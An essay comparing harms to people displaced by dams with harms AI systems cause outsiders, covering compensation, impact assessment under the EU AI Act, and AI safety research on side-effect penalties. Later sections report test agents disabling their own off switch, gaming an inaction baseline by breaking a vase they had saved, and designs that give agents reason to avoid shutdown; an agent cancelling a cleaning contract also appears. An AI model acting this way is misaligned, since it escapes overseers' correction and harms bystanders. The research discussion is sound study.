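The case against the moratorium is that it would deny sustainable development to countries with a lot of potential hydropower. Kenny (2026) makes this argument in *Lessons from the Nepal Dam Disaster*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, though he agrees that the disaster calls for a response. Two weeks before the letter, Pandey pointed out that Nepal had some 260 hydropower projects under construction, and that tens of thousands of jobs and the money of banks and pension funds depended on them.

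The two sides agree on more than their dispute over a moratorium suggests. Pandey also wanted a climate risk assessment before each project is approved, public maps of glacier hazards and emergency plans for workers. He proposed raising the planned share of electricity from sources other than hydropower from 15 per cent to between a quarter and a third by 2035. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen while the assessments are under way. Pandey noted that Nepal has surplus electricity for much of the year, which he saw as giving it room for reform. The surplus also means that a pause would do less harm there than in a country with regular power cuts.

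This disaster supports the proposed ban on dams in dangerous valleys much better than it supports the worldwide moratorium. A flood in the Himalayas is weak evidence about a dam on a slow river in West Africa. Campaigners have other reasons for opposing such dams, which predate the flood. Klemm's *Civil Society Urges The World Bank To Back Out Of Giant Hydropower* reports that more than 100 groups object to planned dams in Tajikistan, Nepal and Africa as costly and unreliable. As early as 1994, the World Bank faced a call from 326 groups and coalitions for a moratorium on its funding of large dams.

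It is also unclear how many dams a moratorium would stop. The Bank withdrew from Sardar Sarovar in 1993, and India finished the dam with its own money. Some campaigners who had fought for the withdrawal privately regretted losing the Bank's moderating influence. Nepal built the $700 million Upper Tamakosi plant entirely with domestic funds, and floods wrecked it in September 2024. A lender that leaves can no longer be blamed for the harm, but residents gain only if the project stops or the next lender is more careful.

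So far the Bank has not agreed to the main demand. At its annual meetings in October 2026, its president, Ajay Banga, did not rule out large hydropower, according to *Climate and energy crises bite in Bangkok* (2026) by The Big Shift Global, which campaigns for renewable energy.

### Changing an AI system before it runs

AI developers can copy the design options more easily than they can copy consent. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a lower dam wall is a narrower set of permissions. The laundry company whose agent cancelled the cleaners' contract could have withheld the power to cancel contracts. It could also have tried the agent at one site for a month, or told it to save only on energy. The company should ask what each permission adds, just as a dam's planners should ask what the top five metres add. If cancelling contracts brings one-tenth of the savings but causes most of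 the harm to outsiders, the company would lose little money by withholding that permission.

Asking every hospital patient for consent would not work, because the patients change every day and the company could never change its detergent if each of them could refuse. Individual consent makes more sense when a few identifiable people face a serious loss, such as the residents of a village that a reservoir would flood. A company that wants an agent to read its workers' medical emails can ask those workers, and should accept a refusal. For larger and changing groups, a company has to rely on representatives.

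Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The system was built to serve the city and its caseworkers, so the applicants were outsiders. Tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often, and the developers adjusted the training data. The city also consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the whole project, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications in 2023. New biases appeared against Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the system.

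The assessment changed the design and later helped end the project, but the representatives' objection alone did not stop it. In the terms used for dams, the city consulted the representatives but did not need their consent. The case also shows why tests before deployment are not enough, because the second set of biases appeared only in the trial. Amsterdam took unusual care, so it is a poor guide to how a typical city or company would behave.

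### The EU's impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and those that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The article exempts systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity.

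The organisation must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must identify the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and must update the assessment when the facts change.

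The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. There is therefore hardly any record yet of what the assessments change.

Unlike the World Commission on Dams' approach, Article 27 does not require a comparison of options. An organisation has to describe the system it has chosen, but it does not have to show that a simpler one, or none, would have done more harm. It does not need anyone's agreement either. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. Public authorities have to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, with restricted access for areas such as policing, while a bank that scores borrowers has no such duty. A private company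 like the laundry would probably not have to carry out an assessment.

Timing also limits an assessment, because the organisation using the system carries it out after another company has designed and trained the model. The organisation can narrow the system's task or refuse to buy the system, but it usually cannot change the training. A village meeting held after the experts have chosen the site is similarly limited.

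Experience with dams gives little reason to expect a written assessment alone to change a design. Upper Trishuli-1 had a climate risk assessment and a study of the whole river basin, but construction continued in the same valley. Environmental assessments seem more often to add something to a project, such as a fish ladder, than to move or stop it. Assessments would probably have more effect if the organisation had to publish them before the decision, compare at least one less harmful design, and answer the representatives' objections in writing. Each requirement would make it harder to treat the chosen design as the only option.

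Firm limits protect people even when nobody represents them. The AI Act bans some uses, such as building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, and these bans have applied since February 2025. International Rivers wants to close mountain valleys to dams, which would work the same way, because people would be protected without having to know about a project or win an argument about its benefits. Another such limit would be a minimum level of welfare that a system may not push anyone below. Bans also block harmless projects that fall under them, so they suit severe harms that are hard to reverse, where a mistaken assessment would do more harm than blocking those projects.

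## Compensating people for what they lose

Planners who do not redesign a dam to spare a village usually pay the villagers instead. Cash has seldom prevented poverty, because it covered only part of what people lost and often came late. Replacement land seems to protect farmers better. China has tried adding a small yearly income for displaced people, funded by levies on electricity.

### The Kaldor–Hicks test

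A project passes the Kaldor–Hicks test in economics if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a dam is worth $100 million to a city and costs the villages in the valley $60 million. The dam passes because the city could pay the villages $60 million and keep $40 million. It still passes if the city pays nothing and the villages lose the full $60 million.

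Economists adopted this weak test because the older, stronger one, the Pareto criterion, would block almost everything. The economist Ravi Kanbur traces the argument in a pair of papers, Cernea and Kanbur (2002), *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement*. Under the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but nearly every project harms someone, and any transfer from rich to poor harms the rich. Kaldor proposed his alternative in 1939, using the example of Britain's repeal of its import taxes on grain. The repeal had cost landlords money, but he argued that since the government could always compensate them, an economist did not need to prove that "nobody in the community is going to suffer".

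The people who lose from a dam are usually much poorer than Kaldor's landlords. Kanbur points out that if nobody pays them, the test simply adds up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight, although a dollar matters far more to a subsistence farmer than to a factory owner. If every dollar the villages lost counted double, their $60 million loss would outweigh the city's $100 million gain. The World Bank put such weights into its operational manual in 1980, but the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees believed staff hardly ever used them.

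One defence of leaving losers unpaid, that gains and losses even out over many projects, works only if each loss is small and losses fall more or less at random. A shopkeeper who loses customers to one new road, for example, may gain some from the next. But a family whose farm disappears under a reservoir loses most of what it has at once, and in India the same tribal peoples have lost again and again. Kanbur accepts that the defence fails for big dams.

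The test can still rule projects out. If the losers from a dam lose more than the winners gain, no payment can leave everyone better off. But the test is only as reliable as the estimate of the losses.

### Why paying for land is not enough

The sociologist Michael Cernea, who helped write the World Bank's resettlement policy, compared studies of displacement from many countries and identified eight recurring risks of impoverishment. Displaced people may lose their land, their jobs and their homes. They may go short of food, fall ill or die more often, and lose social and economic standing. They may also lose access to common property, such as forests and fishing grounds, and be separated from the relatives and neighbours who used to help them. Later versions add lost schooling. Paying people for their fields and houses directly addresses only two of the eight risks.

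Suppose a household earns $1,000 a year: $500 from one hectare of titled land, $300 from grazing and firewood on common land, and $200 in wages from a neighbour's farm. The reservoir will flood all three pieces of land. The government pays the market price of the hectare, $5,000, and nothing for the rest.

Hundreds of neighbours then look for land at the same time, and the price rises by 40 per cent, to $7,000 a hectare. The household spends $400 on moving and on food until the first harvest. The remaining $4,600 buys about two-thirds of a hectare.

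| Yearly income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own land | $500 | $329 |
| Common land | $300 | $0 |
| Wages | $200 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000 | $329 |

The household has received the full market value of its land but lost two-thirds of its income. It may reduce the loss by finding other work, but restoring its old income through land alone would mean buying two hectares at the new price, which would cost $14,400 including the move.

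Like an undercount, this error can make a bad dam look worth building. If the dam yields $10,000 per displaced household before resettlement losses are subtracted, it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test when those losses are $5,000 per household and fails when they are $14,400.

Real payments go wrong in other ways. Cernea lists officials who leave assets out of the count or steal part of the money, and recipients who have never handled a large sum and soon have neither land nor cash. The amount offered can also depend on how hard people fight. In 2002, farmers in San Salvador Atenco resisted the Mexican government's plan to take 3,000 hectares for an airport, and took officials hostage after the police had jailed their leaders. The government then raised its offer roughly sevenfold, but the farmers still refused, and it cancelled the airport. If the higher offer was closer to the land's real value,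 a less organised village would have lost most of that value by accepting the first offer.

Even perfect compensation only returns what people had, so it cannot deliver the higher incomes that resettlement policies often promise or make up for the growth that displaced people miss while they rebuild. Cernea therefore wanted projects to invest in displaced people's new livelihoods as well as compensate them. He cited John Eriksen's comparison of 18 World Bank projects in five countries. Projects for people who chose to settle new land gave them things like free land, tools and training, while projects that forced people to move provided only compensation, though these people had lost far more.

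If a dam's benefits are too small to pay for restoring the livelihoods it destroys, the dam fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. The usual objection, that poor countries cannot afford such investment, is therefore a weak defence of a particular dam, though it may be true of a government's budget as a whole.

Kanbur argues that some poor people will probably end up worse off however carefully a government compensates, and that cancelling the project may leave other poor people without water or power. No method of payment removes that conflict. But the conflict does not excuse a government that never tried to compensate people, and it is a reason to compensate them as fully as possible.

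### What people lost and what they received

In Scudder's survey, landlessness was a problem at 38 of 44 dams and joblessness at 33 of 41. These figures reflect judgements about whether each problem existed at a dam, so they do not show how many families it affected. But they fit Cernea's argument that displacement destroys several sources of income at once.

Resettlement ended well at 5 of the 8 dams where planners had shown some awareness of common property, such as forests that villagers depend on, and at only 3 of the 27 where they had shown none. If awareness were irrelevant, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Still, planners who notice common property may be better planners in general, which could explain much of the gap. Planners can also be aware of common property without replacing it for the people who lose it.

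At Pak Mun in Thailand, the common property was the river. The government's cash payments to fishing households covered the income they lost during construction, but the fish did not come back when construction ended. A hypothetical household that had earned $1,000 a year from fishing and lost 70 per cent of its catch would lose $2,100 over three years of construction and another $14,000 over the next 20 years. A bigger payment would have helped, but a fishing family would still have struggled to turn it into a new livelihood, because fishing grounds like the one it lost were not for sale.

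Fishing households at Pak Mun waited years for compensation, and some people displaced by the Karuma dam in Uganda have waited even longer. Work on the $1.7 billion project began in 2013, and the power station was finished in 2024. More than 400 households are still waiting for compensation or resettlement, according to Witness Radio's *Thirteen years after the Karuma Hydropower Project broke ground* (2026). Some claimants have died waiting. Residents said they had to leave before receiving any money, and that the government later promised some families two acres and a house each but never fully kept that promise. Patrick Owelo lost a eucalyptus plantation and now, at 53, rents a house and does odd jobs.

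Witness Radio relies largely on residents for these accounts, but a committee of Uganda's parliament also reported the debt and put it at about 70 billion shillings. That is roughly $20 million, a little over 1 per cent of what the project cost. Since the builders evidently found the money for the rest, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The government had little to lose by paying late once it had the land.

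Delay reduces the value of a payment even if the full sum eventually arrives. If land prices rise by 6 per cent a year, a fixed award buys less than half as much land after 13 years. A family that rents a house and a field in the meantime may have to spend much of the award repaying debts. Some displaced communities receive reparations only decades later, after many of the people who lost land have died.

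### Replacement land and jobs

A farming family that receives land instead of cash doesn't have to look for a plot in a crowded market, and its members can keep using their skills. Land also protects them from inflation, which would erode a cash payment. But fertile land has to be available, and giving it to resettled families may take it from people who already live in the area. Jobs require less land, which makes them attractive in crowded valleys, but a family is usually more likely to lose a job than a field.

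The Three Gorges Dam in China displaced more than 1.1 million people. For *Following resettled people over time* (2017), researchers surveyed 521 displaced households in 2004 and reached 351 of them again in 2012. By then, rural households that had moved to new farmland were doing better than those that had moved to towns. The families in towns were the most likely to say that their income did not cover their spending and that they had too little food. They had to buy food they had once grown.

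The researchers did not control who went where, so the two groups may have differed before they moved. Work on the dam also inflated the early job figures. In 2003, 32 per cent of the households lived mainly from manual labour, and that share fell once construction ended. A few urban households found jobs in new enterprises in 2003 and earned more than the others. So jobs can compensate people for what they lose, but a planner should count only those likely to continue after construction ends.

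Across the whole sample, average incomes fell after the move and then rose steeply. At one rural site they increased by 440 per cent in real terms between 2003 and 2011. They also rose faster than incomes in the nearby city of Yichang, so general growth in the region does not seem to explain the whole recovery. But a survey of income alone would not have shown that more households were in debt in 2011 than in 2003, that average savings were half what people remembered having before the move, or that more households went short of food than before.

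### Sharing the revenue in China

Part of the recovery at Three Gorges probably came from the dam's earnings. A fund spent some of the dam's revenue on farming, schools, health care and support for displaced people. Such payments, called benefit sharing, are meant to come on top of compensation. A dam earns money for decades, so it can support people for much longer than a single payment can.

China has set aside money from hydropower for reservoir areas since 1981. In 2006 it began a much larger national scheme, funded by levies on electricity, which pays 600 yuan a year to each rural person displaced by a large or medium-sized reservoir. According to a 2021 notice from the Xinjiang region, *新疆维吾尔自治区大中型水库移民后期扶持直发直补资金政策公示*, each person would receive the money for 20 years, or 12,000 yuan in total. The 20 years would start in July 2006 for people who had moved by the end of that June, and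 on the date officials approved them for people who moved later.

Because the scheme pays per person, a labourer who never owned a field gets as much as a landowner, and nobody has to put a price on a forest. People displaced by an unprofitable dam get the same as everyone else. But the scheme works more like a small pension than a share of revenue, because the payment does not rise when the dams earn more.

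*云南87万水库移民共富答卷* (Liu and Zhang, 刘 and 张, 2026), an article in a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the scheme covered 870,840 people in Yunnan province by the end of 2025. Their average income had risen from 924 yuan in 2006 to 18,436 yuan, or 99.57 per cent of the average for rural people in the province. By these figures, Yunnan had almost reached the scheme's official goal of bringing displaced people up to the local rural average.

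The yearly payment cannot explain most of this rise. In 2006, 600 yuan was 65 per cent of a displaced person's average income in Yunnan, but by 2025 it was only 3 per cent. Incomes rose across rural China in those years. Yunnan also added 548,800 people to the scheme after 2006, so officials were probably comparing largely different groups. The figures are the government's own, and *Following resettled people over time* warns that in China the agency carrying out a resettlement usually hires the institute that evaluates it.

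Much of the money did not go to individuals. Yunnan raised 38.2 billion yuan for displaced people over the 20 years, of which 7.3 billion went to direct payments and most of the rest to infrastructure, housing areas and local industries. The central government's money for Guangxi in 2026 also included more for projects (2.04 billion yuan) than for direct payments (1.107 billion), as Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *广西下达水库移民资金37.7亿元*.

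A village road or an irrigation canal can do more for incomes than 600 yuan in cash, and it can benefit the host population too. But displaced people have less control over projects than over cash. Fujian's water department (福建省水利厅, 2026) invites applications for one scheme only from counties whose handling of resettlement money in the previous year was rated at least "good". This discourages waste, but it could deprive people of help because their local officials are incompetent.

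The 2006 rules also excluded rural people who switched to an urban household registration. At Three Gorges, farmers who moved to towns and became registered there fared worst, so such a rule can withhold help from the people who need it most.

The first 20-year payments were due to end on 30 June 2026. Displaced people learned only a week earlier that the General Office of the State Council (国务院办公厅, 2026) had extended the payments by five years. People displaced by new reservoirs will receive payments for 25 years. The amount is still 600 yuan, as it was in 2006, and the levies have not changed either. A payment tied to prices or electricity revenue would have kept more of its value.

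China's scheme is unusual, since IIED's *Sharing the benefits of hydropower to improve displaced people’s livelihoods* describes successful benefit sharing as rare. Development banks and a growing number of governments accept that displaced people have a right to compensation, but Price, Van Wicklin and colleagues found no such agreement about sharing benefits. The Chinese evidence supports a regular income in addition to land or work, but not as a replacement for them, because 600 yuan a year is too little to live on.

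### When payment can work for AI

Before an AI developer relies on payment to protect outsiders, somebody has to be able to identify the people who lose and measure what they lose, and somebody has to be bound to pay. Karuma met the first two conditions reasonably well and failed the third. Harms from AI fail in different places:

| Harm | Can anyone identify the losers? | Can anyone measure the loss? | Is anyone bound to pay? |
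|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres raise nearby electricity bills | Mostly, from the power company's customer list | Roughly | Yes, if the state requires it |
| A laundry's AI agent cancels a cleaning contract | Yes, through the cleaning agency | Yes, as lost wages | Usually not |
| An image generator takes work from illustrators | Only some of them | Hardly | Only under a licence or a court order |
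| An AI assistant reveals a worker's illness | Sometimes | Not in money | Perhaps, under privacy law |

Electricity bills are the most promising case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of an Ohio power company that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The company already has a list of customers and could credit their accounts, so nobody would have to apply. Tenants who pay for electricity through their rent could still miss out, much as people without land titles do at dams. Somebody would also have to work out how much of the $27 the data centres had caused.

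Ohio's regulator has tried to prevent part of the loss instead. Large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still pays for 85. Without this rule, households might have to pay for power lines built for demand that never came. The rule binds the data centre before anyone spends money on the lines, and the families at Karuma had no such commitment in advance.

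Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax can encourage companies to waste less power, but they can also move their computing to a state or country that doesn't tax it. Measuring a building's electricity use is easy, but separating the part used for AI is much harder. The revenue also goes to the treasury. Unless the law passes it on to the people who lost out, they are in the same position as villagers under the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners could compensate them but don't.

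Payments to artists and writers are hard to calculate. Faivre and Cen note that the language model Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that such models process. A 100,000-word book contains perhaps 130,000 tokens. If a developer shared $1 billion among all the authors in proportion to the length of their text, the book would earn its author less than $9. That sum would reflect her contribution to the training data, which may have little to do with the commissions she loses. A writer whose work isn't in the data could lose just as many.

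Job losses are easier to measure than to trace to a cause. The laundry could find the cleaners through their agency and pay their wages until they found other work, but in most places it has no obligation to. When thousands of firms cut staff in the same year, a worker may be unable to prove that she lost her job because of AI. For a similar problem with development projects, Kanbur proposed a general safety net that pays people because they are poor, regardless of which project made them so. It would help the cleaners, but if ordinary taxes funded it, the laundry would have no added reason to keep them on.

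A public fund financed by AI companies would put more of the cost on those who gain. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to start such a fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. If the fund kept its shares in the companies, its value would rise with their success, unlike China's fixed payment of 600 yuan. But the fund would belong to the American public, so a translator in Manila who lost her work to an American model would probably get nothing.

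Payment works poorly for other harms, even if someone is willing to pay. Faivre and Cen consider discrimination and the loss of privacy poor candidates for taxation. If a company had to pay $500 each time its assistant revealed a worker's illness, the company could treat the payment as a fee and carry on, and the worker's colleagues would still know about her illness.

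## Putting outsiders into an AI system's objective

Compensation paid afterwards does not change the original decision. An optimizer would decide differently if its objective already counted what outsiders lose, and software designers can write those losses directly into the objective. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a number called the reward. Outsiders' losses can change what the system learns to do if they lower the reward, but otherwise only by accident.

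### Why an omitted party can lose without limit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward gives it no reason to go around. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so an agent may cause great disruption for a tiny advantage. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might break.

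Suppose an optimizer chooses between plans A and B. Plan A scores higher on the optimizer's objective by an amount g, but causes outsiders a loss h that plan B avoids. If the objective leaves outsiders out, the optimizer chooses A whenever g is above zero, however large h is. If we instead subtract w × h from A's score, where w is a positive weight on outsiders' losses, the optimizer chooses A only if h is less than g / w. With a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 10, it chooses A only if the loss is below 20. As the weight shrinks towards zero, this limit grows without bound.

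This shows only that outsiders can lose enormously. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which losses are unavoidable. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but an agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes, and score higher.

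One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to readers. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four numbers cannot sum to more than 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and, if no attribute can go below zero, reduces the other two to zero, which gives a total of 14.1.

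Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for the person than any level they might name. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns help to produce the first condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the sacrifices keep growing.

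The omitted attributes in this model are things that the agent's own principal values, so the paper is not about outsiders. But the proof about the final state does not depend on who values those attributes. It also applies to the harvest of people downstream, provided the agent can trade that harvest for something in its objective. Where no such trade is possible, the agent's indifference does no harm. For example, a navigation app ignores residents' drinking water but does not take it away.

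Outsiders are also in a worse position than the principal when something goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can steer a suitably slow and efficient agent towards better results by watching it and repeatedly revising its objective. A principal who does not feel the outsiders' losses has little reason to revise the objective for them.

Mentioning everyone in the objective may not be enough to protect them either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines fixed objectives that are based only on outcomes and imperfectly match what people want. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing virtually any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about people's preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour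 is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. A rough allowance for outsiders might therefore work in a moderately capable system and fail in a much stronger one. The theorem does not cover objectives based directly on actions, such as a reward for imitating what a careful person would do.

### A price on displacement

Suppose a planning system can choose between two heights for a dam. The higher dam is worth $500 million and displaces 10,000 people. The lower one is worth $480 million and displaces 1,000. If the system's objective is the value of the dam, it chooses the higher one, and would do so even if that dam were worth only one dollar more.

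If the objective subtracts a price p for each displaced person, the lower dam scores higher when 480 million − 1,000p is greater than 500 million − 10,000p. This is true when p exceeds 20 million / 9,000, or about $2,222.

But the system can subtract only the people somebody has counted. If that is 52 per cent of them at both heights, as in the first estimates at Scudder's nine dams, the system sees 5,200 and 520 people, and the price has to exceed 20 million / 4,680, or about $4,274. These are the scores in millions of dollars, with the winner in bold:

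| Price per person | Higher dam, all counted | Lower dam, all counted | Higher dam, 52% counted | Lower dam, 52% counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | **500** | 480 | **500** | 480 |
| $2,000 | **480** | 478 | **489.6** | 479.0 |
| $3,000 | 470 | **477** | **484.4** | 478.4 |
| $5,000 | 450 | **475** | 474 | **477.4** |

If each displaced person loses $3,000, the extra height gains $20 million and costs the additional 9,000 people $27 million. A system with the correct price per person but an incomplete count still chooses the higher dam. Uneven counting can make the error worse. If surveyors find everyone the lower dam would displace but only 52 per cent of those the higher one would, the price has to exceed $4,762 before the system chooses the lower dam.

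The price changes which dam the system chooses, but nobody receives it as payment. The system compares totals, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does, so the 1,000 people at the lower dam still lose $3 million unless someone compensates them.

### Penalties for side effects

The dam's designer has to know about displacement before putting a price on it. Researchers have tried to avoid this with an impact penalty, a term that lowers an AI system's reward for changes it makes beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form like this:

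total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

A state is a complete arrangement of the agent's world. The function d measures the difference between the present state and a baseline state, and β sets how much that difference matters.

Their own choice for d is relative reachability, which measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x, s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Then:

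d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Suppose the world has ten states and the length of the route to a state does not matter. The agent could have reached eight of them from the baseline but can now reach only five of those eight. The penalty is 3/10 before multiplying by β. Breaking a vase raises the penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

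An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In the dam example, it could give the same penalty for permanently displacing 10,000 people as for displacing 1,000.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some extra goals that it does not have to pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to earn towards that goal if it took action a in state s. Doing nothing is written ∅, and Σ means adding up over all the extra goals:

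penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could earn 10 towards each after doing nothing. An action lowers one figure to 6 and raises the other to 11. The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5, or 0.25 after dividing by 20 as in the second formula. With λ at 0.67, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

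The penalty applies to gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, some agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves around a small board of squares. The agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate permanently into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. They generated the extra goals at random, and as few as five produced careful behaviour. They did not have to tell the agent what counted as a side effect. The simplest version still failed the off-switch test because it took too little account of delayed effects.

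Both methods have a serious gap for outsiders. They measure what the agent itself can still do, so harm to a person registers only if it also changes the agent's options. In an Alignment Forum discussion that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, one participant pointed out that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the attainable utility calculation. Similarly, when the catch of a fisherman below a dam collapses, a system that controls the turbines may lose none of its own options.

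### How the baseline changes the penalty

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and all three of the usual choices can reward bad behaviour:

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
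| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to stop a harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as the baseline for measuring side effects in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal without touching the dish. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, it took the dish off the belt, because letting the person eat the sushi would have changed the world permanently.

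In a test of the inaction baseline, a vase sat on a conveyor belt and the agent earned a reward for saving it from falling off the end. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline.

Stepwise inaction avoided both failures in these tests. To catch delayed harm, this method predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing more after its latest action, and compares that with what would have happened without the action. But it applies the penalty only once, right after the action. In the discussion that Flo summarised, Krakovna described a self-driving car that accelerates towards a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. The car is penalised for the predicted collision when it speeds up. After that,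 driving on counts as doing nothing, so braking brings no reward and may incur another penalty.

The same failures could occur if an AI system controlled the gates of a dam. With the starting-state baseline, it could improve its score by stopping farmers downstream from planting a new crop. With the inaction baseline, it could hold back a flood, collect its reward and then release the water onto the fields it had saved. With stepwise inaction, the system would incur a penalty when it closed the gates for every village the rising water would cover. It would then have no reason to reopen the gates while people were still in their houses.

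Undoing an action is sometimes what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, contrast closing the front door after leaving for the shops, which people want, with putting the vase back on the belt, which defeats the task. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task and keep those that were its purpose, but a penalty on change applies to both alike. One proposed solution is to use the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would not put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then stop collecting reward.

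They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing, so if inaction were the standard of harmless behaviour, a crash would count as harmless. And where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows real harm. They conclude that a penalty must still take into account which changes are bad. Otherwise it could penalize a new well in a village as much as a poisoned one.

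### Rewards that count other people's welfare

Amodei and colleagues had already noted that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put the welfare of others into the reward itself. Their agent finishes its task in some state s′, and then others have to live with the result. The function V(s′) is how well one of them can expect to do from there. The agent does not know exactly what others want, so it works with several possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). Its reward for the final step is:

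α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here γ discounts the future, and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is zero, it ignores its own task.

The sum can be replaced by other rules, and the choice matters a great deal to whoever loses most. Suppose three households each start with a welfare of 10. Plan A leaves them with 0, 20 and 20, while plan B leaves them with 9, 11 and 11. If each household's function has the same probability, three of the possible rules give these scores:

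| Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Average, with no credit for gains above the starting level | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Welfare of the worst-off household | 0 | 9 |

The average favours plan A because the gains of two households outweigh the ruin of the third. The other two rules favour plan B, but neither forbids harm, since a large enough reward for the agent's own task could still make it choose plan A. A designer can also give each household its own coefficient, which could protect people who are already poor or favour the designer's friends.

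Unlike impact penalties, this method counts a fisherman's catch even if the agent has no use for fish. But the agent needs a reasonable estimate of how other people's lives will go, which is hardest to make for the people a census would miss. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that others follow fixed habits and, in the main version, that they act only after the agent has finished. If other people's prospects look bad enough, the agent may gain by never finishing, because that postpones the resulting loss of reward. The tests again used gridworlds, where agents shared tools and a single factory key.

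### Assistants that take control away from bystanders

An assistant can harm an outsider without damaging anything. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work, even though the assistant isn't trying to obstruct them.

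To measure this kind of loss they used empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions give about what happens next. Suppose a bystander chooses equally often between four moves. If each move leads to a different square, her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block her on every side, all four moves leave her where she is, and it is 0. In symbols, empowerment in state s is I(A; S | s), the mutual information between her next few actions A and the resulting state S. Yang and colleagues add this up over time, with less weight on later moments, to get J. Bystander disempowerment is then:

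D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

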